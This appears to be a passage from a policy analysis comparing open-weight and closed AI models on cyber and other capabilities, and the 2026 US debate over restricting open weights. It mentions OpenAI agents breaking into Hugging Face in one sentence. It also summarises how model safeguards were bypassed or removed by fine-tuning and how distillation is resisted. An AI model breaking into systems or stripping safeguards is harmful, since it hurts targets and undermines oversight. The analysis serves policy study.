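The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyberattack tasks, which can be much harder than MMLU questions. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

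The range reflects two kinds of test. The institute gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. At all four difficulty levels, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

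In the other, longer test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber tasks even when it was new.

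AISI regards the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model with the necessary cyber skills may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

It also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large advances of two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October, open-weight models still had not matched either one on Epoch's cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. This was above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), which puts it six to seven months behind. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these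 scores are based on only a few tests.

The two estimates are compatible. AISI's comparison in July matched open-weight models with closed ones released before the April advances, and Epoch's comparison in October shows that those advances were harder to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also found a persistent gap in cyber capabilities since early 2025, although the center compares Chinese models with American ones.

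### Other demanding tasks

On some coding work, the best open-weight model scores close to the leading model. In the results published with its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, 问舟 reports.

In *BioStudyBench* (2026), open-weight models trailed closed ones at analyzing scientific data. The benchmark has 25 tasks based on recent biomedical studies. With access to the data and software tools, four closed models averaged 89% and four open-weight models 70%. These averages depend on which models the researchers selected, and one of the open-weight models was small. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81.3% of the tasks, compared with 94.7% for the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months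 on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The largest gap in these recent tests is in finding errors in mathematics papers. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduces a benchmark of 717 known problems in 200 preprints. Most came to light when the papers' authors corrected them in later versions. Each model read a paper's full source and listed the problems it found, and another model checked the list against the known ones. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known problems, and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 51.5%.

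GPT-6 Astra was also far ahead of the other closed models. GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place, found 54.1% of the problems, Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 found 51.9%. GLM-5.3 was within 3 points of all three. It found 42 of the 47 most serious problems, more than any of those three but fewer than GPT-6 Astra, which found 45.

The scoring also favored GPT-6 Astra because it did not penalize models for reporting problems that were not on the list. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the others reported between 2 and 7. The judge was another OpenAI model, and the K2 Team did not test whether this affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 ran at their maximum. Still, the six open-weight models together found 526 of the known problems, fewer than the 555 that GPT-6 Astra found alone.

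## What does the finding support in arguments about the spread of AI capabilities?

In its policy highlights, Stanford HAI told policymakers that open-weight models "are catching up" and cited the 1.70% gap as evidence. In the same passage, it warned that many benchmarks are poorly constructed. It called only for standardized benchmarking and took no position on whether developers should release model weights. Others have drawn broader conclusions from the figure.

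In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, held a panel on open-source AI in a House of Representatives office building. The event summary, *The State of Open-Source AI and Why It Matters* (2025), says the gap fell from "about 8 percent" to 1.7% and presents open models as good for research and competition. It does not mention Chatbot Arena, and it dates the narrowing to "this year", although nearly all of it happened in 2024. Tech Brew (2025) had quoted a line from the AI Index that also left out the leaderboard's name and said the gap shrank "on some benchmarks".

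In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, safety researchers Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite the AI Index and a 2024 Epoch AI study as evidence that open-weight models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months. They warn that open-weight models could soon reach capability levels that closed developers consider critical. The Arena figure measures the gap as a percentage rather than in months, but other measures also put the lag at under a year, so the warning does not depend on the Arena.

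Some policy papers cite Arena rankings without the percentage. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) notes that open-weight models "routinely beat" GPT-4 on Arena, though OpenAI had released stronger models by then. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues report that the best Chinese open-weight models were tied for first place in December 2025. They add that developers can game the leaderboard, and they advise policymakers to study how people use the models.

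The figure can support three policy arguments, all of which assume that the best open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

| Argument | Further premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction is futile | Anyone can download an open-weight model | Restricting closed models or guarding their weights achieves little |
| Danger spreads | Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it | Releases need limits, or defenders must prepare within the lag |
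| Openness is cheap | Open-weight models cost less, and users can adapt them | Open release spreads benefits and competition at little cost in quality |

### Is it futile to guard closed models?

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay published by the Wilson Center, Frank argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restrictions can push users toward unsupervised channels, and cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips. Both are defending open-weight models against restrictions, but their reasoning also suggests that restricting access to a closed model protects little if an equivalent is free to download.

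Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited that model's release in April 2026 because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes his earlier claim that if the weights had come out by accident, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

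Even a short delay can be valuable. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Lambert considers comparable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the restricted Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in defending its decision to restrict the model, and finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone repairs it. Still, an attacker with the same model in April could have looked for the same flaws. Near parity therefore weakens the case for guarding a model to withhold a capability permanently, but not the case for guarding it to gain time.

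In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule, which placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Freely available open weights were exempt, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. Controls on closed weights can deny foreign users only the capabilities that closed models have and open ones lack, so a narrower gap makes the controls less useful. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it cited burdens on American companies and damage to diplomatic relations, not the narrower gap.

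### Did closed models help open ones catch up?

Restricting access to closed models could widen the gap if open-weight developers are catching up mainly through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Restricting access would do much less if the main causes are independent research and more efficient designs.

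According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), accusations of large-scale distillation had raised concern by October 2026 that the United States would put Chinese open-weight developers on a trade restriction list. That month, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models.

Such accusations do not show how much of the narrowing gap is due to distillation. Meinhardt and colleagues describe another likely contributor, the efficient "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of a model runs for each token.

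Zhou reports that Anthropic responded to distillation attempts with new safeguards, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If distillation is the main cause of the narrowing gap, open-weight models should fall further behind as such safeguards take effect. But a longer lag would not prove this, since closed developers might also have sped up.

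None of this settles what happened in 2024. The accusations concern Chinese companies, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B narrowed the gap to 7 points that summer. The accusations are more relevant to the February 2025 figure, which depended on DeepSeek.

### Do dangerous capabilities spread with the weights?

The argument from danger is right that open release limits a developer's control. Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can switch off external filters and use further training, known as fine-tuning, to remove built-in safeguards. They contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*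 (2026) also describes open releases as irreversible and puts closed models' lead over open ones at less than a year.

How dangerous an open-weight model is depends on what it can do and on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other existing tools. A small gap between open-weight and closed models doesn't show that the open-weight ones are dangerous, because two models can be equally capable and both harmless, or differ widely in capability and both be able to break into a computer.

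In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued advice based on marginal risk. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting those then available, but keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier, so the gap on the Arena was close to its narrowest. By November 2026 the gap was several times larger, but there was more reason to worry because open-weight models had become much more capable.

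In the clearest demonstration, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and these fixes contain clues to the flaws they repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model worked backward from such fixes and compromised six recent Firefox releases. It produced an attack that could read files on a computer whose user had only visited a website. The computing cost was about $1,000.

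The marginal risk also depends on whether a closed model would have helped an attacker as much. Frank argues that closed models can give much of the same textual assistance. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own in this study, and other techniques might give different results. Gomes also points out that closed models can be vulnerable to fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But a closed model's developer can monitor such use and block the customer.

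Arena votes are weak evidence about the spread of dangerous capabilities, because they record which answers people prefer in conversation. On cyber tasks, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026. The gap may be different in biology. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which removing hazardous material from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, although one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. A developer could therefore release a model that does well in chat but knows little about making pathogens. Frank writes that a biological attacker also needs laboratory access, materials and practical skill. These obstacles reduce the danger from text alone, but a model's advice might still help an attacker.

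Lambert became less sure of his view of cyber risk in October 2026. He had written that warnings about open-weight models amounted to a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and that little had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. Critical vulnerabilities in widely used software were then disclosed in a wave known as "Black October". On October 30 he wrote that he largely stood by his position but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive and difficult adjustment across the software industry. He added that the Firefox flaw was only one step in an attack, because a hacker would still have to get victims to visit the website.

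Black October does not settle the question. A rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and Lambert does not trace the disclosures to open-weight models in particular. A few months without a catastrophe is also limited evidence, because attackers need time to turn a new capability into an operation.

Open-weight models help defenders too. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with a closed model, but its safety rules blocked them. They switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, as American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* recounts. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers'. The evidence supports using the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare, for example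 by getting security updates to users sooner, more clearly than it supports a particular limit on releases.

### Who can run the downloaded weights?

Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Its weights alone would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. The largest *K2-Horizon* model is about an eighth as big, and its 758 gigabytes of weights are meant for servers with several GPUs. The smallest model in that family takes up 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone.

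Smaller models are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of a general capability index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. The narrow gap in the AI Index therefore applied to the best model anyone could download, which was usually far better than what people could run on their own computers.

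The need for hardware limits casual misuse more than organized crime, because attackers can rent computers and many could afford the $1,000 Firefox experiment. Hardware matters more for countries that want to run AI independently. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Gomes also proposes building safeguards into chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

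### Does openness cost little in quality?

The economic argument has good evidence on price. The American Action Forum cites a study in which closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and which estimated that switching to open models could have saved consumers and businesses $24.8 billion in 2025. AT&T already uses open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes evidence that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that they compete.

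How much quality is lost by using an open model depends on the task. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports an estimate that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, but this average can hide large differences. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 entered the Arena's ranking for website code in first place. On a test of professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5. With that gap, the closed model would be expected to win 63% of the time, about the same as in the Arena comparison of January 2024.

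Users also need more than quality. In Mozilla's developer survey, 27% named high infrastructure costs as a challenge of using open models, and 17% named inadequate performance. Projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production than those using closed models, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of tools. The savings estimate may therefore overstate how easily companies can switch.

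The economic argument depends less on a narrow gap than the claim that guarding closed models is futile. Near parity strengthens it but isn't required, because a company that sorts customer emails needs a model that is cheap and good enough, even if it doesn't match the leader. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that people adopted DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt and good enough for many uses.

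### The 2026 debate over a ban

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 brought these arguments to Washington. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It noted that closed developers stood to gain from greater scrutiny of their open competitors. Critics included David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

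That headline oversimplified the companies' positions. Two days later, OpenAI joined Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and other industry leaders in a letter against restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied ever seeking a ban. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all models, open and closed, before release, and measures to slow China's AI development.

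The White House chose a lighter approach. On August 4, officials told AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models (Reuters, *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, 2026). Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only American closed models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities would go through voluntary testing before release. Whether a model is tested therefore depends on both its rank and how its developer releases it. By the logic of marginal risk, an open-weight model some months behind the leader could need testing more than the leader does, because nobody can recall it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities in September, after the weights were public.

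Mozilla's September report says Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The American Action Forum reports that the administration was still considering narrower measures against Chinese developers, including adding them to the Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a license. Zhou says the administration had not added them by mid-October, and describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses against distillation and support for American open models.

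Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes banning Chinese models, arguing that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open-weight models pose special risks but wants the United States to build safer ones to give users an alternative to Chinese models. Hedlin cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the gap is four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is more relevant to that argument than a percentage from Chatbot Arena.
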